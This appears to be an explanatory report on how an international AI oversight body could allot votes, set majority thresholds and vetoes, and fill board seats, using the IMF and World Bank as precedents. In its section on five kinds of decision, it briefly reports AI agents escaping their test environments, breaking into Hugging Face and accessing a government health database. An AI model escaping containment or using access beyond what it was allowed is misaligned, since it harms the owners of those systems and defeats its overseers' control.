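# Designing voting and board seats for an international AI oversight body

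## What an international AI body would have to decide

An international AI oversight body (AI body) would be an organization through which states make and enforce common rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence, known as frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for such systems in its 27 member states, but no organization can set them for the whole world. During 2026, heads of government, the UN Secretary-General and several of the companies that build the leading models asked for stronger international oversight. They said a good deal about what it should achieve but very little about how an AI body would make decisions: which states would vote, how much each vote would count, how large a majority a proposal would need, and who would sit in the smaller group that carries out most of the body's work.

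The rules for voting and board seats matter as much as the body's mandate. The power to halt the training of a dangerous model is of little use if the state where the training takes place can block the order, and it is open to abuse if a few rival states can use it to hobble a competitor.

### The calls of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised the idea of an international AI body in the spring. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) described the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and counts China among its members, as a possible model. On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They wrote that one of its goals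 should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed." According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had said a week earlier that a slowdown would probably be good, if anyone could bring one about.

OpenAI's later statements gave the United States the leading role. In July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, which would set standards and make the technology available to the countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that enforcement remained the open question. In early September the company's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open* to press for compatible international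 approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 21 September OpenAI released *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described it as a bid for an American-led coalition on standards.

That same Monday, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to look into founding an international body that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when a model crosses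 a capability threshold. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Of the two strongest AI powers, the United States objects to global governance of AI, while China wants a say in how it is designed. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China responded with the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

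In November, France gathered the first signatories of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): six states, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society representatives. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. That wording leaves binding rules to national governments. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth.

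Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that cannot afford these. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to lead the effort to completion.

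These appeals don't give enough detail to work out who would win a vote. The September call, Altman and Pachocki's post, and Lehane's post contain no rules on votes or seats. Altman's forum has a rough guest list and already has a chair. Guterres came closest to addressing the question. *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him saying that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, but "a voice" could mean a vote, a seat, or only a brief chance to speak. More exact proposals appear only in the draft treaties that researchers and campaigners have written.

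### Assembly, Board and Secretariat

Most large international organizations have an Assembly, a Board and a Secretariat. Every member state sits in the Assembly, which meets rarely, often once a year, and reserves the most serious decisions for itself. The Board is smaller, meets far more often and makes most of the decisions. The Secretariat, made up of the permanent staff and their head, prepares the papers, gathers the evidence and carries out the Board's decisions.

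Institutions use confusingly different names for the Assembly and the Board. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, and at the World Bank, which lends for development, the Assembly is called the Board of Governors and the Board is called the Executive Board or the Executive Directors. At the IAEA, the Board is called the Board of Governors and the Assembly is called the General Conference.

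The number of votes each member of an Assembly or a Board holds is its vote weight, and the share of votes a proposal needs to pass is the threshold. Suppose five states have vote weights of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, for a total of 100. With a threshold of 51 percent, the four smaller states can outvote the largest if they all agree, because they have 60 votes between them. With a threshold of 70 percent, they can pass nothing without the largest state. It then has a veto, the power to block a decision alone, even though the treaty does not explicitly grant one. In general, if the threshold is *q* percent, any member with more than 100 − *q* percent of the votes has a veto.

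Smaller states can block a decision by combining their votes. The two with 25 and 8 votes form a blocking minority because together they hold 33, which leaves only 67 on the other side. Treaties can also grant a veto explicitly. The UN Charter gives one to each of the five permanent members of the Security Council on all matters except procedural ones.

A Board small enough to work cannot give each of 190 countries its own seat. One solution is the constituency, a group of countries that elects one director to fill a shared seat. If the three smallest states in the example formed a constituency, their director would represent 35 votes, the second-largest total on the Board. However, that director might never express the views of the state with 8 votes.

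### Five kinds of decision

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of tasks that an international institution might take on. Under rulemaking and enforcement, it includes setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs to AI such as computing power and data. An organization with those tasks would have to make at least five kinds of decision. For each kind, it matters which members gain from inaction, because a high voting threshold or a veto makes it easier for them to get the result they want by blocking a decision.

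The most obvious decision is whether to adopt a rule, either a safety standard that developers must meet or a capability limit that no developer may cross without permission. Until a rule passes, developers can carry on as before. Delay therefore suits the companies at the frontier and the states that host them, while other states gain from action because they bear the risk and see little of the profit. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made roughly this complaint at the November summit, saying that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them.

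These sides are not fixed. A leading company may welcome a standard that it already meets and its competitors do not. A state that is catching up may see a capability limit as a way to keep it behind, and stall for that reason. Interests also change over time. Ho and colleagues doubted that such an organization could update its standards as fast as AI advances, and once a standard is out of date, whoever benefits from the gap will block the revision.

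A finding that a state or a developer has broken the rules is more like a verdict. The accused gains from delay, as does the government that hosts an accused company, while anyone harmed by the breach gains from prompt action. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If an AI body had been sitting that week, Australia would have had good reason to want a quick ruling, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, would have had some reason to ask for a longer inquiry.

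A competitor also gains from a finding of guilt, whether or not the finding is true. This is a good argument for having inspectors establish the facts and the Board decide only how to respond. Inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, as SiliconANGLE observed, but developers train frontier models inside data centers that outsiders can hardly see into. An accused state could therefore keep asking for more evidence for a long time and still sound reasonable.

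A developer gains most from delay when the body is considering an urgent measure, such as pausing a training run or withdrawing a model. Three weeks of argument may give it time to finish the run. Nearly everyone else gains from speed if the danger is real. If it is not, the paused company loses money and falls behind its rivals for no reason, so the body also needs some protection against false alarms. The September call proposes an institution that can "convene states" when a model crosses a threshold, but stops short of letting it order such measures. Mottley would avoid the vote altogether by giving her government a "kill switch", which she agreed it should have, to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Barbados could use the switch without anyone else's consent, but only to end a model's use there. It could not stop a model from being trained in California or Hangzhou.

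Membership decisions are more routine in most organizations. Existing members lose a little influence when they admit a new state, so they can wait, while the applicant cannot. A member facing suspension tries to delay the decision. For an AI body, suspending a state with frontier developers would create a particular problem, because it would release from the rules the state the body most needed to bind. Suspension would be a penalty only if membership carried something valuable. Altman's forum would offer access to the technology, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in November that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market. Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of giving states a reason to take part among the main open questions about such an organization.

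The last group of decisions concerns the organization itself: its budget, the choice of its head, and amendments to the treaty. Delay over the budget helps the members that pay the most, because the Secretariat needs the money more urgently each month and they do not. States that depend on the body for testing and technical help want the budget agreed. Delay in choosing a head helps anyone who is comfortable with the incumbent or with a vacancy. Delay over amendments helps the members that the existing rules favor, while states that have become more important since the signing want change. This last conflict might arise early, because the leading countries in AI could change within a few years.

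### Why the IMF and the World Bank, and where they mislead

The IMF and the World Bank are the obvious sources of evidence. Governments designed both at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Both now have about 190 members, and both have used weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, from the start. Few organizations have kept states as unequal as the United States and Tuvalu under one set of voting rules for so long. Their members have had to decide what the weights should measure, how to change them as economies rise and fall, and how to represent every member on a board of about two dozen directors. An AI body would face the same problems, and it could consult eighty years of records on how the two lenders' solutions worked.

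A country that borrows from the IMF has asked for the money and accepts conditions to get it. The members with the most votes are mainly the ones that supply the funds, and the conditions seldom fall on them. In an AI body, the states strongest in AI would have the most to lose from restrictions. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. If votes followed strength in AI, as votes at the IMF follow economic size, the strongest states would also have the most power to refuse restrictions.

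Deadlock would also have different effects in the two bodies. If the IMF's directors cannot agree on a loan, the IMF doesn't lend the money. That can be terrible for the country that asked, but the harm mostly starts there. If an AI body's directors could not agree on a limit on training, the training would continue. A high voting threshold protects creditors' money at the IMF, but in an AI body it would protect developers' freedom to proceed. The designers of an AI body would need to account for this difference before applying any lesson about thresholds from the IMF.

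The IMF comes closer to overseeing powerful countries when it reviews the economic policies of nearly all its members, including rich ones, each year. But a government that does not need a loan is free to ignore the advice, so these reviews are not an encouraging model for restraining powerful countries.

Organizations that set safety rules face the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues compared their proposed governance organization with the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets them for controls on money laundering. The IAEA is the companies' favorite precedent, and Altman argues from it that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. Rivals did so to some extent, but the agency policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union went on building their arsenals.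 An AI body modeled on it might do useful work in many countries without ever constraining the two that prompted the calls of 2026.

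## How the IMF and World Bank allot votes

The IMF and the World Bank give each member votes in proportion to its financial stake, plus a small, equal number of basic votes. At the IMF, the stake is the member's quota, the sum it has agreed to put into the common pool. At the World Bank's main lending arm, it is the number of shares the government owns. Because votes are calculated from these stakes, the main dispute is over how large each country's stake should be.

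### From economic data to a suggested quota

IMF staff start with four figures for every country: its GDP, openness, variability and reserves. They express each one as a percentage of the world total and combine the percentages in a formula:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

They then scale the results so that the shares add up to 100 percent. The members adopted this formula in 2008 to replace several older ones. An IMF staff paper on the earlier talks records broad support for a simpler and more transparent formula, with at most four variables and GDP as the most important measure of size.

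The variables measure different things because an IMF quota has several uses. A quota sets a member's compulsory contribution and most of its votes, helps determine how much the member can borrow, and fixes its share when the IMF issues new reserve assets to all members (IMF, 2026). Some variables measure how much a country could lend, and one measures how likely it is to need a loan.

GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year, represents a country's capacity to contribute and its weight in the world economy. Converting GDP at market exchange rates shows what a country's output would buy abroad. Converting it at purchasing-power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in local prices, such as a haircut costing far less in Addis Ababa than in Zurich, and makes poorer economies look larger. The formula uses a blend, 60 percent at market rates and 40 percent at PPP. Developing countries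 had long wanted PPP included, according to an IMF account of the 2008 reform. The argument for market rates is that the IMF lends in foreign currency, and low prices at home don't increase how much of it a government can contribute.

Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers. It is meant to show how much the country depends on stable trade and payments, which the IMF exists to protect. It helps Europe a good deal, because trade between Germany and the Netherlands adds to both countries' openness, while trade between California and Texas adds nothing to US openness.

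Variability measures how far a country's receipts from abroad and its net capital flows swing around their trend. A country that depends on copper exports, for example, can lose much of its foreign income in a bad year and need a loan. In January 2013 the IMF's Executive Board reported considerable support for dropping variability from the formula, and a later IMF staff paper, *Quota Formula*, tested versions without it, but the formula still includes it.

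Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets that a country's authorities hold. They show how easily the country could supply money to the IMF, but they count for only 5 percent of the total. Even China's $3.5 trillion of foreign exchange, the largest holding in the world, therefore has a limited effect.

Suppose a country has 4 percent of world GDP at market rates and 6 percent at PPP. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.8 percent. If it also has 3 percent of the world's openness, 2 percent of its variability and 8 percent of its reserves, the weighted sum is 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 4 percent.

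The exponent of 0.95 then moves a small share of the total from large economies to small ones. If one country's weighted sum is ten times another's, the exponent reduces the ratio to 8.9. A ratio of 1,000 falls to about 708. Wider gaps shrink proportionally more, so the smallest economies gain the largest percentage. An exponent of 1 would leave the shares unchanged, and one below 0.95, such as the 0.925 that IMF staff have simulated, would compress them further. The adjustment leaves countries far from equal, but it gave small ones a reason to accept the package.

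### What the members do with the formula

The IMF's quota formula is meant to "guide the assessment" of members' quotas (IMF, 2008), but the members negotiate the actual quotas. No member's quota can change without its consent, so a country whose share is larger than the formula suggests does not have to give up the excess.

Politics has shaped IMF quotas from the beginning. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised the first formula in the 1940s, recalled in a memoir that his superior, Harry Dexter White, told him roughly how large the US quota should be and that Britain, the Soviet Union and China should have the next largest, in that order. Mikesell then looked for weights that would produce this result.

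Later adjustments have been more open, but they too have gone outside the formula. In 2006 the members gave special increases to China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey, whose quotas were far below the shares their economies would justify. The next large reform gave part of its increase to countries whose quotas lagged behind their blended GDP, according to the IMF's quota table (2010). That calculation leaves out openness, variability and reserves. In the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018), the staff considered limiting how much share any one member could lose, to reassure those who stood to lose the most.

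Members can also bypass the formula by raising every quota by the same percentage, which enlarges the pool without changing the shares. They approved such an increase, of 50 percent, in 2023, but as of August 2026 not enough members had consented to it. In April 2026, the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed principles that keep the same approach, under which formulas should guide changes in quota shares and no single review should change them excessively.

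### From quotas to votes

The IMF states quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), its own unit of account, worth about $1.30 each at the end of 2024. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus its basic votes. The IMF (2025) lists the votes of nearly every member at 30 April 2025. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, is one of the smallest members, and the IMF gives its quota as SDR 2.5 million. That quota and the list are enough to show the calculation for both Tuvalu and the largest member.

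| | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| IMF quota (SDR million) | 82,994.2 | 2.5 |
| Votes from the quota | 829,942 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,394 | 1,477 |
| Share of all votes | 16.49% | 0.03% |

Basic votes make up 98 percent of Tuvalu's total and less than 0.2 percent of the US total. They reduce the ratio of US votes to Tuvalu's from about 33,000 to 1 to about 560 to 1. Without them, the United States would have 17.4 percent of all votes, almost a full percentage point more than it has now.

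Each member's 1,452 basic votes come from a fixed percentage of the total vote. Originally every member had 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 percent of the total. That number stayed the same while quotas grew many times over, so by the early 2000s basic votes had shrunk to around 2 percent. The 2008 reform raised the number and permanently set the combined share of basic votes at 5.502 percent. In April 2025 there were 5,041,052 votes in total, and 5.502 percent of that, divided equally among 191 members, is 1,452 each. If the 50 percent increase takes effect, each member will have about 2,178. The fixed percentage matters more than the one-off rise, because without it the next general increase in quotas would have started to shrink the share of basic votes again.

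The votes in the 2025 table still applied in the summer of 2026. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reports 4,459 votes for Ethiopia, the same number as in the table. Ethiopia has well over 100 million people but only three times as many votes as Tuvalu. One weakness of basic votes is that they protect states regardless of population, so a poor, populous country gains relatively little from them.

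### Four systems at the World Bank

The four financing organizations in the World Bank Group count votes separately. The World Bank's *Voting Powers* sets out the rules for each.

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, lends mostly to middle-income countries. Each share carries one vote, and basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total, almost the same proportion as at the IMF. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* for April 2026 lists 466,319 votes for the United States and 873 for Palau, another small Pacific state. Of Palau's votes, 16 come from its shares and 857 are basic votes.

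Governments pay in only a small part of the price of their IBRD shares. The rest is a guarantee that the bank can call on if it cannot repay its bondholders. Members again negotiate how many shares each country may buy. According to *Analysis of World Bank voting reforms* (2010) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at both institutions, members considered economic weight, gifts to the bank's fund for the poorest countries, and a promise to move over time toward "equitable voting power" between developed and developing countries. A rich country could therefore strengthen its position at the IBRD by giving to that fund.

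The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies in developing countries, uses the same voting rules as the IBRD but has its own shares.

Donors refill the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, every three years. At each refill, members adopt a resolution that allots new votes. Some are subscription votes, which depend on the money a member puts in, and others are membership votes, which come with being a member. The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) describes the method as tied to donor commitments. A government that gives heavily in one decade and then stops will gradually lose voting share to those that keep giving. An owner of IBRD shares keeps its votes without paying more, although its percentage falls when others buy more shares.

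The fourth arm, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation. Its members fall into two categories, which were originally for developed and developing countries, and each member chooses its category when it joins. Each member has one vote per share plus parity votes, which the agency calculates so that both categories have the same total. This works because there are more developing countries. Suppose 25 developed countries together have 6,000 share votes and 150 developing countries have 3,500. If every country receives 20 parity votes, the developed countries gain 500 and the developing countries gain 3,000, so each group has 6,500.

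In the table below, the US percentage for the IBRD comes from its April list, and the percentages for the other three arms come from the World Bank's *United States* (2026) page.

| Arm | Source of votes | What earns a country more votes | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBRD | Shares and basic votes | Economic weight, past gifts to IDA | 15.98% (April 2026) |
| IFC | Shares and basic votes | Capital put into the arm | 17.00% (April 2026) |
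| IDA | Subscription and membership votes | Repeated giving | 9.56% (December 2025) |
| MIGA | Shares and parity votes | Capital, within a fixed balance between two groups | 14.81% (June 2025) |

Parity guarantees developing countries half of the votes at MIGA, which basic votes of 5 or 6 percent could not do. Votes within each category are still unequal. The United States has almost 30 percent of the developed countries' half, and a developing country with few shares has few votes. An AI body could likewise divide votes equally between states that host frontier developers and states that do not, if its founders could agree on which states belong in each group. MIGA avoided that dispute by letting members choose their category, but this would be risky if one category offered a clear advantage.

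### Who has the votes now

| | IMF, April 2025 | IBRD, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 15.98% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% |
| European Union (27 states) | 25.5% | 22.6% |
| Africa (54 states) | 6.5% | 7.4% |

Britain has about another 4 percent of the votes at each institution, so Europe's lead is even larger when counting the whole continent. Africa's 54 states together have slightly more votes at the IMF than Japan, and about a quarter of the African states' votes are basic votes.

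China has the widest gap between economic size and votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) puts China's share of world GDP at 3.6 percent in 2000 and 17.7 percent in 2024, at market rates. Its votes have also risen, making it the third-largest member, but much more slowly. Vestergaard and Wade (2025) also find that voting power at the World Bank differs considerably from economic weight.

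The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of GDP, but by choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, it let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, but took care to keep enough votes to block major decisions. A government can evidently accept fewer votes than its economy would justify if it keeps enough for its purposes.

### Should the countries that pay decide?

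The usual argument for tying votes to contributions is that rich countries will not hand over money they cannot control. A finance minister who asks a legislature for billions has to explain who will decide how to spend them. If countries that contribute almost nothing hold a majority of the votes, the legislature may refuse, leaving nothing to lend. Votes in proportion to contributions give large contributors a reason to join and stay.

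American debate over the pending quota increase fits this argument. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, which explains the proposal before Congress, stresses that voting shares will stay the same and that no other country will gain relative power. Developing countries also accept part of the argument. The *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* of the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinate their positions on international finance, calls for a "quota-based" IMF with adequate resources. The group wants larger quotas for its members but does not challenge the principle of weighting votes by quota.

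The Congressional Research Service notes that China has increased its contributions to parts of these institutions where paying more brought little or no extra voting power, so gaining formal votes cannot be its only reason to pay. But dissatisfaction with its voting share also helped persuade China to create its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. A big contributor with too few votes may keep paying while it builds an alternative.

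Votes at the IMF follow contributions, but a country can contribute only as much as the existing members allow. China cannot increase its share of the votes just by offering more money, because a larger Chinese quota share means a smaller one for other members, and they have to agree to it. Countries that did well in earlier quota rounds therefore keep an advantage that their present willingness to pay does not explain.

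The main objection to contribution-based votes is that the people most affected by the IMF's decisions have the least say in them. According to the IMF's own figures, 48 countries drew loans from it in the financial year that ended in April 2025, and together they had about 6 percent of the votes, slightly less than China's share. Argentina took half of the money that the IMF lent on ordinary terms that year and had 0.7 percent of the votes. Ethiopia borrowed four times its quota and had 0.09 percent. T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF* argues that the formula favors high-income countries and that a small quota limits a country's access to emergency support as well as its representation.

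Defenders of the system reply that borrowers who controlled a lender could vote themselves large loans on easy terms, and the creditors would soon withdraw. This is a good argument for limiting the borrowers' power, and a fund probably can't exist without some imbalance in favor of creditors. But it is hard to see how the argument justifies 6 percent. It also doesn't explain why a country's votes should depend on a formula that includes the volatility of its exports.

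The reply is much weaker for an AI body, which would need inspectors and computers but no capital to lend. A few rich states could easily cover its budget, so their funding would be a poor reason to give them control. Their cooperation would be much harder to replace than their money, since the body could do little without access to the data centers on their territory. The conflict of interest that weakens borrowers' case for more votes at the IMF would also weaken the case of states that host frontier developers, because the restrictions would fall on their own companies.

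## Majority thresholds, vetoes and deadlock

A member's power to block decisions depends as much on the majority threshold as on its share of the votes. The founders of an AI oversight body could therefore agree on vote weights and then undo that agreement through the threshold they choose.

### The price of agreement

Members of an international organization want it to decide things efficiently, but they also want protection from each other. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that no voting rule now in use reconciles these aims well. They describe a conflict between decision costs, which are the time and concessions needed to gather enough votes, and exploitation costs, which are the losses a member suffers when the others outvote it. Raising the voting threshold increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs. In *The Calculus of Consent*,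 Buchanan and Tullock had earlier used decision costs to explain why a group would sensibly accept less than unanimity.

Raising a majority threshold can quickly make decisions harder to reach. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the share of all possible combinations of the IMF Assembly's 191 members that could pass a proposal. The share was about half at a threshold of 50 percent, 26 percent at 58 percent and 20 percent at 60 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 percent therefore removed more than half of the winning combinations, and the IMF's highest threshold is 85 percent. Governments do not combine at random, so these figures don't predict how often real proposals would fail.

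Posner and Sykes also predict that similar states will accept low thresholds, because a member loses little when it is outvoted by states that want the same things, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) by the research group Forethought. They predict the same for patient states, which can accept a defeat today because they expect to win other votes later. An AI body would have neither advantage. A few members would host nearly all the frontier developers, and most would host none. A government that thinks the next three years will settle who leads in AI has little reason to accept losing a vote now in the hope of winning one in year five. The leading states would therefore probably insist on a high threshold.

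Founders of past organizations have chosen very different voting rules. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classified 266 organizations that governments created between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent began with majority voting and equal votes, 35 percent with unanimity and 20 percent with weighted votes. Half of the organizations had fewer than ten founding members, so the figures are less informative about bodies with worldwide membership. They also cover only each organization's main rule at its founding. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) found an abrupt, widespread rise in consensus decision-making, in which a proposal passes if no member formally objects, in data on 219 organizations. However, in a survey of about 1,000 delegates that Forethought summarizes, those who worked under consensus rules thought their organizations were worse at solving problems.

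A better argument for unanimity than national pride is that international organizations have no police, so a decision works only if the members choose to carry it out. Maggi and Morelli modeled this mathematically in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* and found that unanimity was the best system under a wide range of conditions. Compliance would be an acute problem for an AI body whose members outvoted a state with frontier data centers.

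### What the IMF decides by 50, 70 and 85 percent

The IMF uses three voting thresholds. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes cast, so abstentions don't count (Gold (1976), *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*). The other two are 70 and 85 percent of all the votes members hold, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The first row of the table below draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, and the others draw mainly on the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016).

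| Threshold | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Loans, policy decisions and many other matters |
| 70% of all votes | Rates of charge on loans; postponing a repayment; the interest rate on SDRs; suspending or restoring a member's voting rights |
| 85% of all votes | Changing IMF quotas; issuing SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member (with a majority of governors); amending the treaty (with three-fifths of members) |

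Gold described the decisions requiring 70 percent as operational but not quite routine, and those requiring 85 percent as more important to the international monetary system. He admitted that no single explanation covered everything in the 85 percent group. Critics sometimes exaggerate the reach of the 85 percent rule. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* says it applies to votes on "substantive issues", but a loan of several billion dollars, which is surely substantive, needs only a simple majority.

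With 16.49 percent of the votes, the United States can veto decisions that need an 85 percent majority but not those that need 70 percent, where a veto takes more than 30 percent of the votes. No other member has a veto at either threshold. Japan, China and Germany together hold 17.53 percent, enough to block a quota increase, which needs 85 percent. Japan, China and India together hold 14.85 percent, which is just short. At the 70 percent threshold, no three members can block a decision, even if the United States is one of them.

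The United States can block treaty amendments on its own in some parts of the World Bank but not in others. According to Forethought, amendments need 85 percent of the votes at the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the bank's main lending arm, and at the International Finance Corporation. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes at the first and 17 percent at the second, enough to block an amendment alone. At the International Development Association, the fund for the poorest countries, amendments need 80 percent and the United States has less than 10, so it would need allies to block one.

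### How 80 percent became 85

The IMF's 85 percent threshold entered its treaty with the First Amendment, which took effect on 28 July 1969. The text, reprinted in the New Zealand Parliament's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968), required 85 percent for quota changes that followed a general review. Other quota changes and amendments still needed 80 percent. The usual account is that the IMF raised its top threshold from 80 to 85 percent to preserve the American veto as the US share of votes fell. That is right about the 1970s, but the 85 percent rule already existed by then.

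The larger change came out of the 1976 quota review, in which members agreed to double the share of the major oil exporters without reducing the collective share of other developing countries. The industrial countries therefore had to give up votes. The United States agreed to fall from 20.75 to 19.96 percent, which would have left it 0.04 points short of a veto at an 80 percent threshold. According to Gold, it accepted the cut on the understanding that the remaining 80 percent requirements, including the one for amendments, would rise to 85. The Assembly approved the Second Amendment on 30 April 1976, and it took effect on 1 April 1978.

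The deal was a good trade for the United States. Before it, the US share was only 0.75 points above the level at which the country would have lost its veto. The United States gave up less than one point of its share, and the margin grew to almost five points. It has since shrunk to about a point and a half.

The United States can block the removal of its own veto at the IMF, because lowering the 85 percent threshold would take an amendment that itself needs 85 percent. It has also used its position to delay changes it had negotiated, most famously the 2010 quota reform. An AI body could lock in its first distribution of power in the same way. If the leading states in AI change within a few years, a state that has fallen behind could keep a veto that no longer reflects its importance. Setting an expiry date for the high threshold in the original treaty would be easier than removing the threshold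 later.

### Vetoes written into a treaty

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto that doesn't depend on their share of the votes. Each of the Council's 15 members has one vote, and a substantive resolution needs nine votes in favor and none against from a permanent member. According to Forethought, the rule exists because the great powers insisted on the veto and smaller countries insisted on a majority large enough that the five would need several of their votes. As a result, any seven of the ten elected members can also block a resolution by withholding support, if they coordinate.

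Britain and France have kept their vetoes through eighty years of relative decline, and the UN Charter cannot be amended to remove those vetoes without their consent. An unwritten veto, which a member holds because its share of the votes is large enough to block a decision, lasts only while that share stays above the blocking level. This makes it the better choice for an organization whose members' relative power is likely to change, provided the voting weights change too. The written veto is milder when a member abstains. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a Security Council resolution, whereas an American abstention at the IMF defeats any proposal that needs 85 percent of the total voting power.

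The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot compel a state to correct it. If an AI body relied on the Council in the same way, the United States and China could veto enforcement whatever voting thresholds the body's Board used, even if its own rules gave no state a veto.

### Double majorities and caps

A double majority requires two kinds of support. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, many decisions need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population (Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75*). The population requirement alone would let the three largest countries block a proposal, so the rules require at least four states to block one.

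The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority so that neither donors nor recipients can approve a program without support from the other group. If its Council cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the support of members that represent 60 percent of the participating states and 60 percent of the contributions. Amendments to the IMF's Articles of Agreement also need a double majority, of three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes.

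Campaigners want to extend the double majority to other IMF decisions. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) argues that a second count, by number of states, would give developing countries more influence without changing anyone's quota. Large shareholders would have to build coalitions with poorer ones, and the extra discussion should produce more stable decisions. This is a reasonable case for a lender whose borrowers mainly want to stop policies that harm them. But a second count also makes proposals harder to pass. Most members of an AI body would worry more that it would fail to act, and they would gain from a double majority only if the threshold for weighted votes were lowered at the same time.

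Mohseni-Cheraghlou (2022), in *Inequality starts at the top*, would deal with the veto directly. He proposes a double majority for the IMF and World Bank in which no member's share could reach the blocking level, and in which at least *N* countries would have to combine to reject a proposal. He leaves *N* open, but the cap it implies is easy to work out. With a threshold of *T* percent, no group smaller than *N* can block if

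Maximum share for any member = (100 − *T*) / (*N* − 1)

If the members want a rejection to require at least four countries, a threshold of 85 percent means capping each country at 5 percent of the votes, which would take votes from the United States, Japan, China and Germany. At a threshold of 70 percent, the cap is 10 percent, and only the United States is above it. Lowering the threshold therefore allows a higher cap, which takes votes from fewer members.

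The second count can create new blocking groups. Mohseni-Cheraghlou suggests population as an alternative to one vote per country. China and India together have about 35 percent of the world's people, so they would be close to having a joint veto under the EU's rule that the countries in favor must represent at least 65 percent of the population.

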